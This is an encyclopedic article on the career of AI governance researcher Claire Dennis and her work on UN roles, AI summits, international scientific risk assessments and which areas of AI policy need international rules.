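# Claire Dennis: career and research in international AI governance

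## From diplomacy to AI governance, 2015 to 2023

Claire Dennis is a researcher on international artificial intelligence (AI) governance and a former United States diplomat. AI governance means the rules, institutions and practices that governments, companies and others use to steer how people build and use AI. Dennis has worked on it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, and as an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a research group at the University of Oxford. In 2023 she joined ERA's Cambridge research programme. She now works on AI governance at Microsoft, according to *Alumni outcomes*, ERA's page about former fellows.

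### Journalism and the State Department

Dennis earned a bachelor's degree in international affairs and Spanish from George Washington University in 2015. She then spent a year reporting from Colombia, according to her student profile at Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA). The Colombian government had been in formal talks with the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group, since 2012. In September 2015 the two sides promised a final accord by the following March, but they missed that deadline. Later biographical notes describe her subject more broadly as conflict and organised crime in Latin America, but none names the outlets she wrote for.

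Dennis worked on progressive political campaigns in the United States, including Bernie Sanders's presidential run, before joining the State Department in 2018 and becoming a consular officer at the embassy in El Salvador. There she received the department's Superior Honor Award, which Princeton SPIA's profile *Claire Dennis* attributes to her leadership in opening up temporary work visas that let Salvadoran farmers take jobs in the United States. The profile, from the second year of her master's degree, lists international development as her field and ethical labour migration as her cause, and does not mention AI.

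### Princeton, the UN Secretariat and climate policy

The degree was a Master in Public Affairs, with a certificate in science, technology and environmental policy. During it, Dennis also worked at the United Nations, though accounts of her role differ. Princeton SPIA records a summer internship in the Executive Office of the Secretary-General, which supports the head of the UN. The internship was probably in 2022, since she graduated in 2023. *Claire Dennis*, a staff note from the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), a UN think tank, instead calls her a former "strategic consultant" in that office's Strategic Planning and Monitoring Unit. Oxford Martin School's *Claire Dennis* gives the same job title without naming the unit.

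The internship and the consultancy may be the same job. *Claire Dennis*, a spring 2023 profile on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, already mentions past work on "strategic planning" in the Secretary-General's office, which would fit an internship in the planning unit. But ERA reports that Dennis pursued opportunities with the UN and the US government after the summer of 2023, so the consultancy may have been separate. No source gives dates for it.

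She came to AI through climate policy. ERA records that she represented Princeton at COP27, the 2022 UN climate conference in Egypt. According to Princeton SPIA's podcast *Dean's Dialogue* (2022), Princeton students and faculty went there to observe, so she probably did not negotiate. She was also a policy fellow at the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that develops certification programmes for AI systems, where she advised governments, non-profits and companies on using AI for climate action.

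This work led to *We need to use AI to fight climate change*, an article dated 30 May 2023 that OECD.AI lists among Dennis's publications. It argues for using AI to model the climate, cut the energy that industrial equipment uses, predict harvests and give early warning of floods. But the money and skills needed for this are going elsewhere. Private investment in AI reached $91.9 billion in 2022, but most of it went to a few industries such as healthcare, data processing and retail. In a survey of more than 1,000 leaders of AI or climate initiatives, 78% named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle.

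The article recommends that policy makers include climate in the rules for AI and support research. The draft EU AI Act of the time, for instance, would have required developers of high-risk systems to assess and report foreseeable environmental harm, and the article suggests that certification schemes and technical standards could include similar checks. For research, it recommends giving scientists access to computing power and government data, and training more people. It also suggests that technology companies could require customers to show a commitment, such as carbon neutrality, before selling them large AI systems or compute (the chips and computing power that train and run AI models).

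That last proposal is the boldest and the least developed. A cloud company that turned away a paying customer would presumably lose the sale to a rival, and the article offers no solution to this. It also doesn't estimate how much carbon AI could save. It connects Dennis's two interests by presenting AI as both a tool against climate change and a similar hazard. The article compares releasing AI into the world to releasing carbon into the atmosphere, a large experiment with unknown effects.

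### The ERA fellowship

In the summer of 2023, Dennis went to Cambridge as a research fellow in AI governance. OECD.AI's *Claire Dennis* lists her host as the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), while the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) lists her among its own fellows for that year. Both refer to the same fellowship, but OECD.AI names its former organiser. CERI started in 2021 as a University of Cambridge project on existential risks, the threats that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future. In December 2022 its organisers handed the fellowship to ERA, a new non-profit project, and CERI continued as a student group, as ERA explained at the time.

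The paid fellowship ran for eight weeks, from 3 July to 25 August. ERA chose 31 fellows from more than 600 applicants (Trinity College, Cambridge, *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme*, 2023). Each fellow proposed a project, refined it with a research manager before arriving, and worked with a mentor, usually a more senior researcher in the field. Publication was not the main aim, and the programme's founder, Nandini Shiralkar, described it as a place to build a community of people with a shared mission.

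Dennis chose to study the UN's potential role in AI governance. ERA reports that she regards the fellowship as a turning point because it brought her into a community of researchers when AI policy was moving fast. ERA has an obvious interest in publishing such testimonials, but the dates partly support this one. Dennis was already writing about AI before she arrived, and between May and September her focus shifted from what AI could do for the climate to how countries could govern AI, which has remained her field. Her UN experience was now directly relevant to her research. After the fellowship, she co-wrote another paper on international AI governance before moving to GovAI.

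### The working paper on the UN and foundation models

The fellowship resulted in a working paper for UNU-CPR, which Dennis wrote with Jason Hausenloy of the United Nations University. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) was intended for the Multistakeholder Advisory Body on AI, which the UN had recently announced and which might shape a future international institution. Hausenloy and Dennis thanked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the AI governance researchers Robert Trager and Lennart Heim, among others, for their input.

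The paper is about foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Its main example is GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. Hausenloy and Dennis list ten features that make such models hard to govern, several of which compound each other. Even the developers cannot explain how a model reaches its answers, so its abilities can go unnoticed until late. For example, outside researchers adapted the image model Stable Diffusion to produce music months after its release. Evaluators can test a model by prompting it, but no set of such tests proves that it is safe, and in 2023 companies ran many of the tests on their own products.

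Releasing a trained model makes matters worse because anyone with a copy can carry it across a border, modify it and remove its safeguards. Hausenloy and Dennis feared that future models would help people to design pathogens or mount crippling cyberattacks. Regulators have to write rules before they know what the technology will do, and they have few experts to consult. The paper puts the number of researchers working purely on AI safety at between 100 and 500 worldwide. Development was concentrated in a handful of mostly American companies, which limited what an organisation of states could do.

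Companies whose own leaders warned of disaster kept building AI. Some observers suspected that the warnings were marketing. Hausenloy and Dennis instead explain this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more until the resource fails. The resource is "society's capacity to benefit from AI without tipping into disaster", which they liken to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Societies can adapt to new technology only so fast. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead and protects nobody, since its competitors carry on. The climate article had left the same problem unsolved for the cloud companies it discussed. Hausenloy and Dennis conclude that only binding oversight of all developers can work.

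They then ask whether an existing international body could serve as the model for that oversight, and go through four candidates:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and inspectors might track AI chips much as they track uranium. But inspectors need agreed standards, which did not exist for AI, and only a few dozen leading experts were then carrying out evaluations.
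- CERN, the European physics laboratory, shows how states can pool money for research too expensive for any one of them. It was never meant to limit risk, however, and it never stopped anyone else from building a particle accelerator.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards that national regulators then enforce, which spares the pride of powerful states. It takes about two years on average to adopt one, and an AI version would need a treaty that looked out of reach.
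- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science for governments, on a yearly budget of roughly $6 million. It has no power to enforce anything, and AI companies disclose little for such a panel to assess.

Hausenloy and Dennis consider the IPCC model the most promising first step and recommend a scaled-down version. Dennis returned to the idea of scientific assessment in later work.

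Their choice follows from their view of the UN. They argue that its strength is its legitimacy. The UN helped to establish norms against weapons in space through the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and it gives a hearing to poorer countries that face AI's risks but have none of the leading companies. Its weaknesses are expertise, speed and reach. Only 2% of UN agendas between 1980 and 2015 concerned science and technology, and the companies that control AI are not members. So the functions they assign to the UN are mostly diplomatic: building norms, convening governments and companies, mediating disputes, and helping countries that lack the capacity to regulate. Technical regulation would develop elsewhere, and the UN would help to spread it.

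They base the detailed advice on eight conditions from Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for her work on how communities manage shared resources.

| Ostrom's condition | What the Advisory Body should do |
|---|---|
| Define the commons | Focus on extreme risks and on keeping humans in control, from the research stage onward |
| Fit rules to context | Promote common practices among national regulators, and put them into treaties once they have proved effective |
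| Let people help write the rules | Engage the US and China first, and hold consultations around the world |
| Monitor | Help governments to evaluate models, and work towards global technical standards |
| Apply sanctions | Draft guidelines so that states impose matching penalties, such as fines or market bans |
| Resolve conflicts | Develop mediation between AI companies and regulators |
| Secure legitimacy | Bring companies into public forums while guarding against their capture of the process |
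| Work at several levels | Try out rules in regional and small-group partnerships, and train officials in poorer countries |

The paper's fastest timetable was ambitious. UN member states would endorse the consultations in September 2023, the month the paper appeared, and have a draft Universal Declaration on AI ready for a summit the following year. The most contentious proposal is that the Advisory Body should press for a halt to releasing frontier models, the most advanced of their day, for anyone to download and modify until the world has agreed on how to manage the risk. This conflicts with Hausenloy and Dennis's concern for poorer countries, for which such open models can be the cheapest way to gain access to AI. In response, they recommend giving more countries a say in the rules and a share of the benefits, but advise against spreading access to the development of frontier systems.

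Enforcement is a larger difficulty. If voluntary restraint fails because competitors carry on, it is not obvious why norms from a body without enforcement powers should succeed. Hausenloy and Dennis propose starting with norms, followed by national laws that bind the companies, and then perhaps a treaty among all 193 UN members after years of building trust. That is a reasonable account of what the UN could manage in 2023. But it shifts the competitive pressure from companies to states, since a government that regulates alone may also fall behind, and Hausenloy and Dennis expect countries with leading AI companies to be reluctant to give up authority. Their plan therefore depends heavily on the United States and China acting together, which is why they ask the Advisory Body to make an arrangement between those two governments a global priority.

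## Posts and collaborators since 2023

### GovAI, AIGI and UNU-CPR

After the ERA fellowship, Dennis joined GovAI as a Research Scholar. Her biographical notes give no start date, but she was there by January 2025, when a policy memo on AI summits listed GovAI as her affiliation. An older version of GovAI's *Team* page, with a 2024 copyright notice, names her as one of ten Research Scholars. The page lists Research Scholars after Senior Research Fellows and Research Fellows, so the post is probably a junior research grade.

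Dennis was also a research affiliate of AIGI, which lists her subjects as the design of international institutions and global benefit sharing. Benefit sharing here means efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. AIGI does not define the affiliate role. At GovAI, most affiliates have a main job elsewhere, such as at Google DeepMind or in the office of Finland's president. Dennis's position at AIGI was probably similar, with GovAI as her main post.

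Her third post was at UNU-CPR, which had published her working paper on the UN and foundation models. As a non-resident Senior AI Policy Adviser, she supported the centre's research and initiatives on international AI governance. Non-resident advisers usually work from outside and have another job, and UNU-CPR describes her in the same note as a researcher at GovAI and AIGI. The centre now lists her as former personnel but does not give the dates of her appointment.

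### The move to Microsoft

Oxford Martin School still lists Dennis as a GovAI Research Scholar and AIGI affiliate, but ERA reports that she has moved to Microsoft.

| Date of the copy | Source | Position given |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2025 | ERA | Research Scholar at GovAI |
| 16 March 2026 | ERA | Works on AI governance at Microsoft |
| August 2026 | Oxford Martin School | Research Scholar at GovAI, affiliate of AIGI |
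| 26 November 2026 | GovAI | Neither staff nor affiliate |
| 3 December 2026 | ERA | Microsoft in her profile, GovAI in a list lower on the page |

GovAI's own list is the best evidence of whether Dennis still works there, because GovAI knows who its staff are, while Oxford would have to hear about a change before correcting its profile. The Oxford profile is also undated, so the August copy shows only that the page was still online. Such pages can stay out of date for years. In October 2025, OECD.AI still said that she would begin her Cambridge fellowship "this summer", meaning the summer of 2023.

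The GovAI list shows that Dennis has left, but not where she went. ERA is the only known source for her job at Microsoft, and it gives no title, team or start date. The claim is still fairly credible because ERA rewrote her profile to include it. In September 2025, ERA described her as "now a Research Scholar" at GovAI. By March 2026, it had put that post in the past tense and added Microsoft. The list lower on the page is probably out of date.

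Dennis most likely works at Microsoft and probably left GovAI between September 2025 and March 2026. The September date is less certain because ERA's earlier profile may also have been out of date. She could still be an AIGI affiliate, since a job at a technology company would not rule that out, but the only evidence is the Oxford pages that still list her old employer.

### The International AI Safety Report

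ERA also says Dennis "led the International Report on AI Safety" while at GovAI. This is presumably the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. She appears in the report's contributor lists, but others are listed in the leading roles.

Yoshua Bengio chaired the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. The report lists Sören Mindermann as scientific lead and Daniel Privitera as lead writer (Bengio, 2025). Dennis is one of eight secretariat members listed under the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Two other members worked at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

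The secretariat supported the writers and organised the review of their drafts. Bengio thanked the British government for its operational support, and stressed that it had agreed to leave the scientists completely independent. Secretariat staff therefore helped to run the project but did not decide the report's conclusions.

ERA may mean something narrower, such as that Dennis led the secretariat or part of its work. The list is alphabetical and gives no job titles, so it neither supports nor excludes this. The claim that she led the report is unconfirmed and, taken literally, probably wrong.

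It is also unclear how this work fitted with her GovAI post. ERA describes it as part of her time there, but the contributor list places her under a government institute. A secondment would explain both, but no source mentions one. GovAI researcher Sam Manning was also in the writing group, and GovAI was one of the outside organisations that reviewed the report.

The dates of her involvement are only partly known. The AI Safety Institute was already providing the secretariat when the interim version came out in May 2024. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) does not name the British staff, but Dennis may have been one of them. She was still in the secretariat in October 2025, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues published *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, a shorter report between full editions.

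Her name is missing from the *Second Key Update*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues published a month later, and from the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026. This would fit a change of job in the autumn of 2025, but a gap in these lists does not always mean that someone has left. Lambrini Das, another member of the secretariat, is absent in November and back in February.

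### Co-authors

Dennis's closest collaborators were mostly colleagues. When she was a Research Scholar at GovAI, Stephen Clare was a research manager there and Manning was a senior research fellow. She wrote with both about which parts of AI governance need international rules and how countries might share AI's benefits. All three also worked on the Safety Report in different roles. Manning wrote for both full editions, and Clare became one of the two lead writers for the updates and the 2026 edition.

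Robert Trager gave input to the UN paper in 2023 and later worked with Dennis at two Oxford organisations, GovAI, where he was international governance lead, and AIGI, where he was a researcher. Hadrien Pouget, another AI policy researcher, co-wrote a paper with her about international scientific assessments of AI's risks.

Author lists like these show who worked on the same text and where they were employed at the time, but rarely who had the main idea, who drafted which part or how closely the authors worked together. This matters most for papers with many authors, where a listed author may have spent months on the work or only commented on a draft.

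### The memo on AI summits

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo on the international AI summits, has the longest author list, with 30 names sorted by contribution. Four primary authors at AIGI, including Trager, contributed most to the direction and content, and five others were main co-authors. Dennis is one of the remaining 21, the "secondary co-authors", and her name comes last. In some fields the last place belongs to the senior researcher, but the memo gives that title to Trager.

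Her part in it was therefore probably small. The memo also states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation, so it is not evidence of her own views. It does show the circle she worked in, which included Bengio, researchers at Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University, and two Google DeepMind staff members.

Velasco and colleagues published the memo on 3 February 2025, shortly before the third summit, in Paris. The first two summits, at Bletchley and in Seoul, had produced a joint declaration on AI safety, voluntary safety commitments from companies and the Safety Report. Velasco and colleagues attribute this success partly to the fact that the G7, the OECD and the UN had no forum devoted to the most capable AI systems. They also credit the regular meetings. In Seoul, for instance, governments got companies to promise to present their risk management plans at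 the next summit.

Companies' later actions offer some support for this. Bengio and colleagues found that by November 2025 at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. However, companies that wanted to reassure customers or head off regulation had reasons to publish apart from the summits.

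The memo warns that this success depended on improvisation. Each host had to organise a complex event quickly and win commitments from governments and companies. The early hosts knew a lot about AI safety, but later ones might not. Other forums were also multiplying, and political attention could shift elsewhere.

The memo argues that an international initiative needs a clear scope. It cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out substances that damage the ozone layer, as one that succeeded partly for this reason. It considers three scopes for the summits. The summits could cover only the risks of advanced AI, which would keep them focused but might seem too negative. They could also cover its opportunities, such as faster scientific discovery. Or they could include wider topics such as misinformation and the future of work, as the French hosts were doing, but this could draw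 them into older disputes, such as the regulation of social media.

Velasco and colleagues propose a compromise with two tracks. The first would deal with the governance of advanced AI and would bring together the leading AI countries and companies. The second would cover the use of AI in the public interest and include many more countries. They then set out how the series should run:

- The countries in the first track would choose each host from among themselves two years ahead, through bids and a vote, with regions taking turns where feasible.
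- A small permanent team would stay on from one summit to the next, and each host would add its own staff.
- The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate with each other. A committee of first-track countries would set the agenda on advanced AI, and the host would set the agenda for the second track.
- Leaders would continue to meet once a year, and ministers and technical experts would meet in between to check progress on earlier promises.
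- The organisers would keep in regular contact with the UN and with the international network of AI safety institutes.

The plan would give the summit series institutional memory and make it less dependent on any one government. But each host would keep the final say over what its summit produces, so a government with other priorities could still change the series' direction. The summits' names suggest this was already happening. Bletchley was an AI Safety Summit, Paris an AI Action Summit, and India's in 2026 an AI Impact Summit. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion and called for fair access to data and computing power. Under the memo's plan, much of that would belong in the second track.

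The hardest question is which countries to admit to the first group. The memo suggests choosing them based on their AI capabilities, expert talent and regulation, and on whether they have jurisdiction over leading developers. A small group could reach agreement faster than the whole UN, but most countries would have no direct say over systems that could affect them. This problem of legitimacy led Hausenloy and Dennis to want a role for the UN. The memo recommends contact with the UN, but that would not give the excluded countries a vote.

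The memo would give companies a seat, or at least observer status. The practical argument for this is that they build the systems and know the most about them. But they would also help shape the rules that bind them, and the memo, which has two authors from Google DeepMind, proposes no specific safeguard against this in its recommendations on participation.

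## Research on a shared scientific view of AI risk

Dennis had a much larger role in an earlier paper on how governments could reach scientific agreement about AI's risks. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that no single organisation can bring this about. They propose that the UN and its member states produce a broad report together, and that independent scientists write a faster one on advanced AI.

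The paper grew out of a workshop that AIGI held in July 2024 with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Participants met under the Chatham House rule, so they could use what they heard but not reveal who said it. Dennis and Hadrien Pouget of Carnegie contributed equally and listed their names in random order. Jon Bateman of Carnegie and Robert Trager of AIGI were core contributors and helped convene the workshop. Another 20 people were co-authors, including staff from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, and from the research lab of the AI company Cohere.

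The paper came out on 27 August 2024 with a note that, given the number of authors, authorship does not imply agreement with every point. Dennis was one of the two main authors, though, so she probably agreed with its central recommendations.

### Why AI is hard to assess

A shared understanding of a problem does not guarantee that states will cooperate, but Pouget and colleagues argue that progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation would have been impossible without one. Even agreement on what is still unknown would help, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a late 2024 OECD.AI article about the paper. Without such agreement, governments hesitate because they fear doing both too little and too much.

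Climate science is the obvious model, and Dennis had already favoured a small version of the IPCC in her 2023 working paper on the UN. But AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, which scientists study with large datasets and complex models. AI researchers have no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting, and their estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability can differ by decades.

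Companies also hold much of the evidence. According to the OECD.AI article, industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities only 15. By 2022, more than 70% of people with new AI doorates were going into industry. Official scientific reports usually rely on peer-reviewed papers and government data, but AI researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review, and companies keep their most current data private.

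Politics adds to the difficulty because governments see AI as a source of economic and military strength. Time may also be short. The IPCC took nearly a decade to set up and another two years to publish its first report, but in 2024 some people in the AI industry expected human-level AI within three years.

### What the Safety Report lacked

The main effort at the time was the International AI Safety Report, then called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Britain had launched it at Bletchley with the support of 28 countries and the EU. The report reviews existing research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and on how well developers can test such systems and reduce the risks. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the scientists who write the report control the text.

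Pouget and colleagues considered the interim version of May 2024 the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of these risks. They also saw four limitations:

- It left out narrower tools that already had large effects on society, such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms.
- It discussed only risks, although many governments care at least as much about AI's benefits. Ireland's representative objected that the tone was "excessively negative".
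- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the British government set the procedures alone.
- The writers relied on published sources and had no way to use classified information or companies' private data, or to consider the public's views.

Pouget and colleagues wanted two reports because these problems are hard to fix together. A report that also covered AI's benefits would appeal to more countries, including China and France, which want to build up their AI industries. But it would take longer and give governments more to disagree about, and Britain and the United States might worry that it diluted the discussion of risk. Governments are also more likely to accept findings that they helped to write, but their involvement can slow the work and weaken its conclusions.

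### The two-track proposal

For the UN report, Pouget and colleagues recommend an approach like the IPCC's. IPCC scientists write long assessments, and representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary line by line. A full cycle takes five to seven years, but governments can more easily use the findings in their own policies because they have already accepted them. The negotiations also build relationships between officials. The UN's AI report would appear every few years and cover a wide range of risks and benefits chosen by member states.

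Pouget and colleagues also considered two looser models. IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, accepts a wider range of evidence, and governments scrutinise its summaries less closely. But a 2019 review suggested that IPBES needed to do more to influence policy. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, lets governments review its drafts but not approve them. The group thought this model would work less well for AI, which changes faster than radiation science and has more to do with economics and security. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the material on AI's risks and still fail to win governments' support.

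The independent report would cover only the risks of advanced AI and come out at least once a year. An international group of academics would control the text. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would not help write the answers. The academics could then work with companies, check and use research that has not been peer-reviewed, and discuss uncertain future scenarios that governments might otherwise dispute.

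Unlike the British-led report, it would have a permanent home and long-term funding. Pouget and colleagues assessed three possible hosts and found that none did well on all four of their criteria: competence, independence, ability to withstand political and commercial disputes, and how much of the world the host includes.

| Possible host | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Technical expertise, contact with AI companies, and Britain's experience with the first report | New institutes of varying size, from only ten countries and the EU, without China |
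| OECD | A long record of yearly technical reports, and earlier work on AI | Needs consensus among 38 mostly wealthy members, which do not include China |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental body that brings together scientific organisations | Independence from governments and a wide membership | Funding that often comes project by project, and possibly less influence with companies |

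They advised against giving the UN both reports, because the UN lacked the British institute's technical knowledge and its politics could affect the independent report. But they conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most workable.

The two reports would still support each other. The UN could formally request the independent report each year as a source for its own work, and the two teams could share experts or send observers to each other's meetings. But the independent scientists would not have to wait for the UN to finish or align their findings with the UN's. The UN would also need other sources, since some governments might reject a report that relied on a single outside group.

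The main worry about the UN report is that political interests could override the science. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. The danger is greatest where the evidence is uncertain, such as in estimates of how likely future scenarios are. Pouget and colleagues would accept less scientific independence in the UN report and protect it in the other one. The public could read both, so people would have another account if the UN summary were weakened.

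This would protect the science but not guarantee that governments use it. Pouget and colleagues expect any reasonable UN process to give great weight to a fair and well-made independent report. Governments that want to play down a risk may not give it that weight.

### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN chose a different design. In September 2024, its members agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that members adopted without a vote on 26 August. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI and publish one report a year, with shorter briefs when needed. The report should be relevant to policy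 without prescribing it.

The Panel's broad scope matches the proposal, but its timing and relationship with governments differ. Member states appoint the experts and hear from the Panel's leaders up to twice a year, but the resolution gives them no power to approve or change the report. This makes the Panel more like the radiation committee than the IPCC.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) offered the UN another option in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They suggested that a council of 40 member states approve each yearly report and be able to change its wording by a two-thirds vote. Dennis was not an author of this proposal, though Trager had worked on both. It also recommended giving Britain's AI Safety Institute a leading role in the working group on risk, which would have made it easier to combine the UN's work with the Safety Report.

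The negotiations help to explain why governments got so little control over the Panel. Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a limited way for governments to guide the Panel and more say in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

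There is no evidence that the 2024 paper led to the Panel. Minkara, on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington, describes the Panel as the direct result of a recommendation by a high-level body that advised the Secretary-General. When Pouget and colleagues were writing, drafts of the UN agreement already included a scientific panel, so they were responding to an existing plan.

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Panel therefore lacks the support of the country where most leading AI companies are based. Giving governments a greater role would probably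 not have changed the American position, since the United States objected to the UN's involvement in the subject.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, about four months after the Panel first met. It covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The Panel warns that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because if they wait for clear evidence of a risk, it may be too late to act. It also finds that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. The Panel moved much faster than the UN process that Pouget and colleagues had in mind, although the United Nations (2026) does not expect the first comprehensive report until 2027.

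Critics still question the Panel's independence, even though governments cannot edit its report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the Panel has not published its members' interests or the size of its donations, and that the report plays down disagreements between experts. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Neither criticism shows that anyone distorted the findings.

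Tucker and colleagues also think the report emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk too much, and the harms of existing systems too little. Pouget and colleagues had feared instead that a scientist-led UN process would dilute the discussion of risk. That does not seem to have happened in the preliminary report.

### The Global Dialogue

The Panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the Dialogue, in the same resolution as the Panel, so that governments, companies, researchers and others could discuss international cooperation on AI. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

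Consultations before the meeting supported the view that countries want different things from AI governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked building their capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their work.

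The Dialogue provides some of the political engagement that Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN. But governments there discuss a finished report without having to agree on its findings, so they can more easily ignore the parts they dislike. The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Tanner and colleagues note that its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### The Safety Report since 2024

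The International AI Safety Report is the closest match to the proposal. It has continued beyond its first one-year mandate and still focuses on general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, who had full control of the content.

The International AI Safety Report does not seem to have found the permanent international home that Pouget and colleagues wanted. The 2026 edition has a British government report number, which suggests that Britain still runs the process. The report also has not become much more inclusive, since 29 countries nominated advisers for that edition, compared with 30 for the 2024 interim version.

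The links between the two reports are mostly informal. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN nominates an adviser to the Safety Report, and the UN report cites the Safety Report's 2026 edition when discussing the evidence dilemma. Pouget and colleagues had expected some experts to work on both reports. They had also suggested a formal agreement, but the General Assembly's resolution does not provide for one.

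As a result, the two efforts overlap more than they would have under the 2024 proposal. Independent experts write both reports, and both are meant to appear about once a year, so the main difference is that the UN's covers more subjects. Neither gives governments a text they have negotiated and approved, which was the main purpose of the UN report in that proposal.

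## Research on what needs international rules and on sharing AI's benefits

In the autumn of 2024, Dennis turned from how states could study AI's risks together to the wider question of which parts of AI governance need international cooperation. Cooperation takes time and resources, and states cannot negotiate about everything. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) compare nine policy areas and find a strong case for international action in five.

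Dennis is the first of the paper's 17 authors, and Clare is the second. Trager and Lennart Heim, who had both given input on Dennis's UN paper, are also authors. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partners, lists six organisations behind the paper, including GovAI and a Stanford laboratory.

### Four reasons to cooperate

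Internationalisation means moving a governance task from single states to cooperation between states. The paper uses four factors that give states a reason to do this:

- **Cross-border externalities** are effects on people outside the country where a system was built. A model trained in one country could, for example, help criminals to attack a hospital in another.
- **Regulatory arbitrage** happens when a company escapes strict rules by moving its work to a country with looser ones. Governments may then keep their own rules weak for fear of losing business.
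- **Uneven governance capacity** means that some governments lack the experts, money or legal powers to oversee AI.
- **Interoperability** is the ability of different countries' rules and technical systems to work together. Where they clash, companies face a divided market, and safety measures may work less well.

Bengio lists the same four problems in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Clare was a lead writer of that report, which may explain the overlap.

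Governments can also cause these problems. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri points out that countries, like companies, use regulation strategically to protect their interests. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Marwala (2026) warns that if rules stay fragmented, one group of countries and companies could control AI while everyone else follows rules they did not write.

The nine areas cover data, computing power and AI models:

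| Area | What it involves | Benefit of internationalising it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Supervising companies that rent out computing power to AI developers | Strong |
| Content provenance | Tracing where images, text and other content came from, including whether AI made them | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testing what models can do and how safe they are | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Recording and sharing reports of harm | Strong |
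| Risk management protocols | Setting out how developers should find and reduce risks | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protecting personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Recording where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Deciding who can obtain advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of particular groups | Lower or mixed |

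The Centre for Future Generations concludes that the areas with lower or mixed benefits suit national rules or lighter cooperation. That seems sensible for bias, since countries differ over what counts as unfair discrimination and already have their own laws on it.

### Cloud computing and chips compared

Oversight of compute providers illustrates how the factors can all support the same conclusion, although this reasoning is not the paper's own scoring. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies. Governments could require those companies to check who is renting very large amounts of computing power and to report worrying cases. Heim (2024) explores how such a scheme could also include verification and enforcement.

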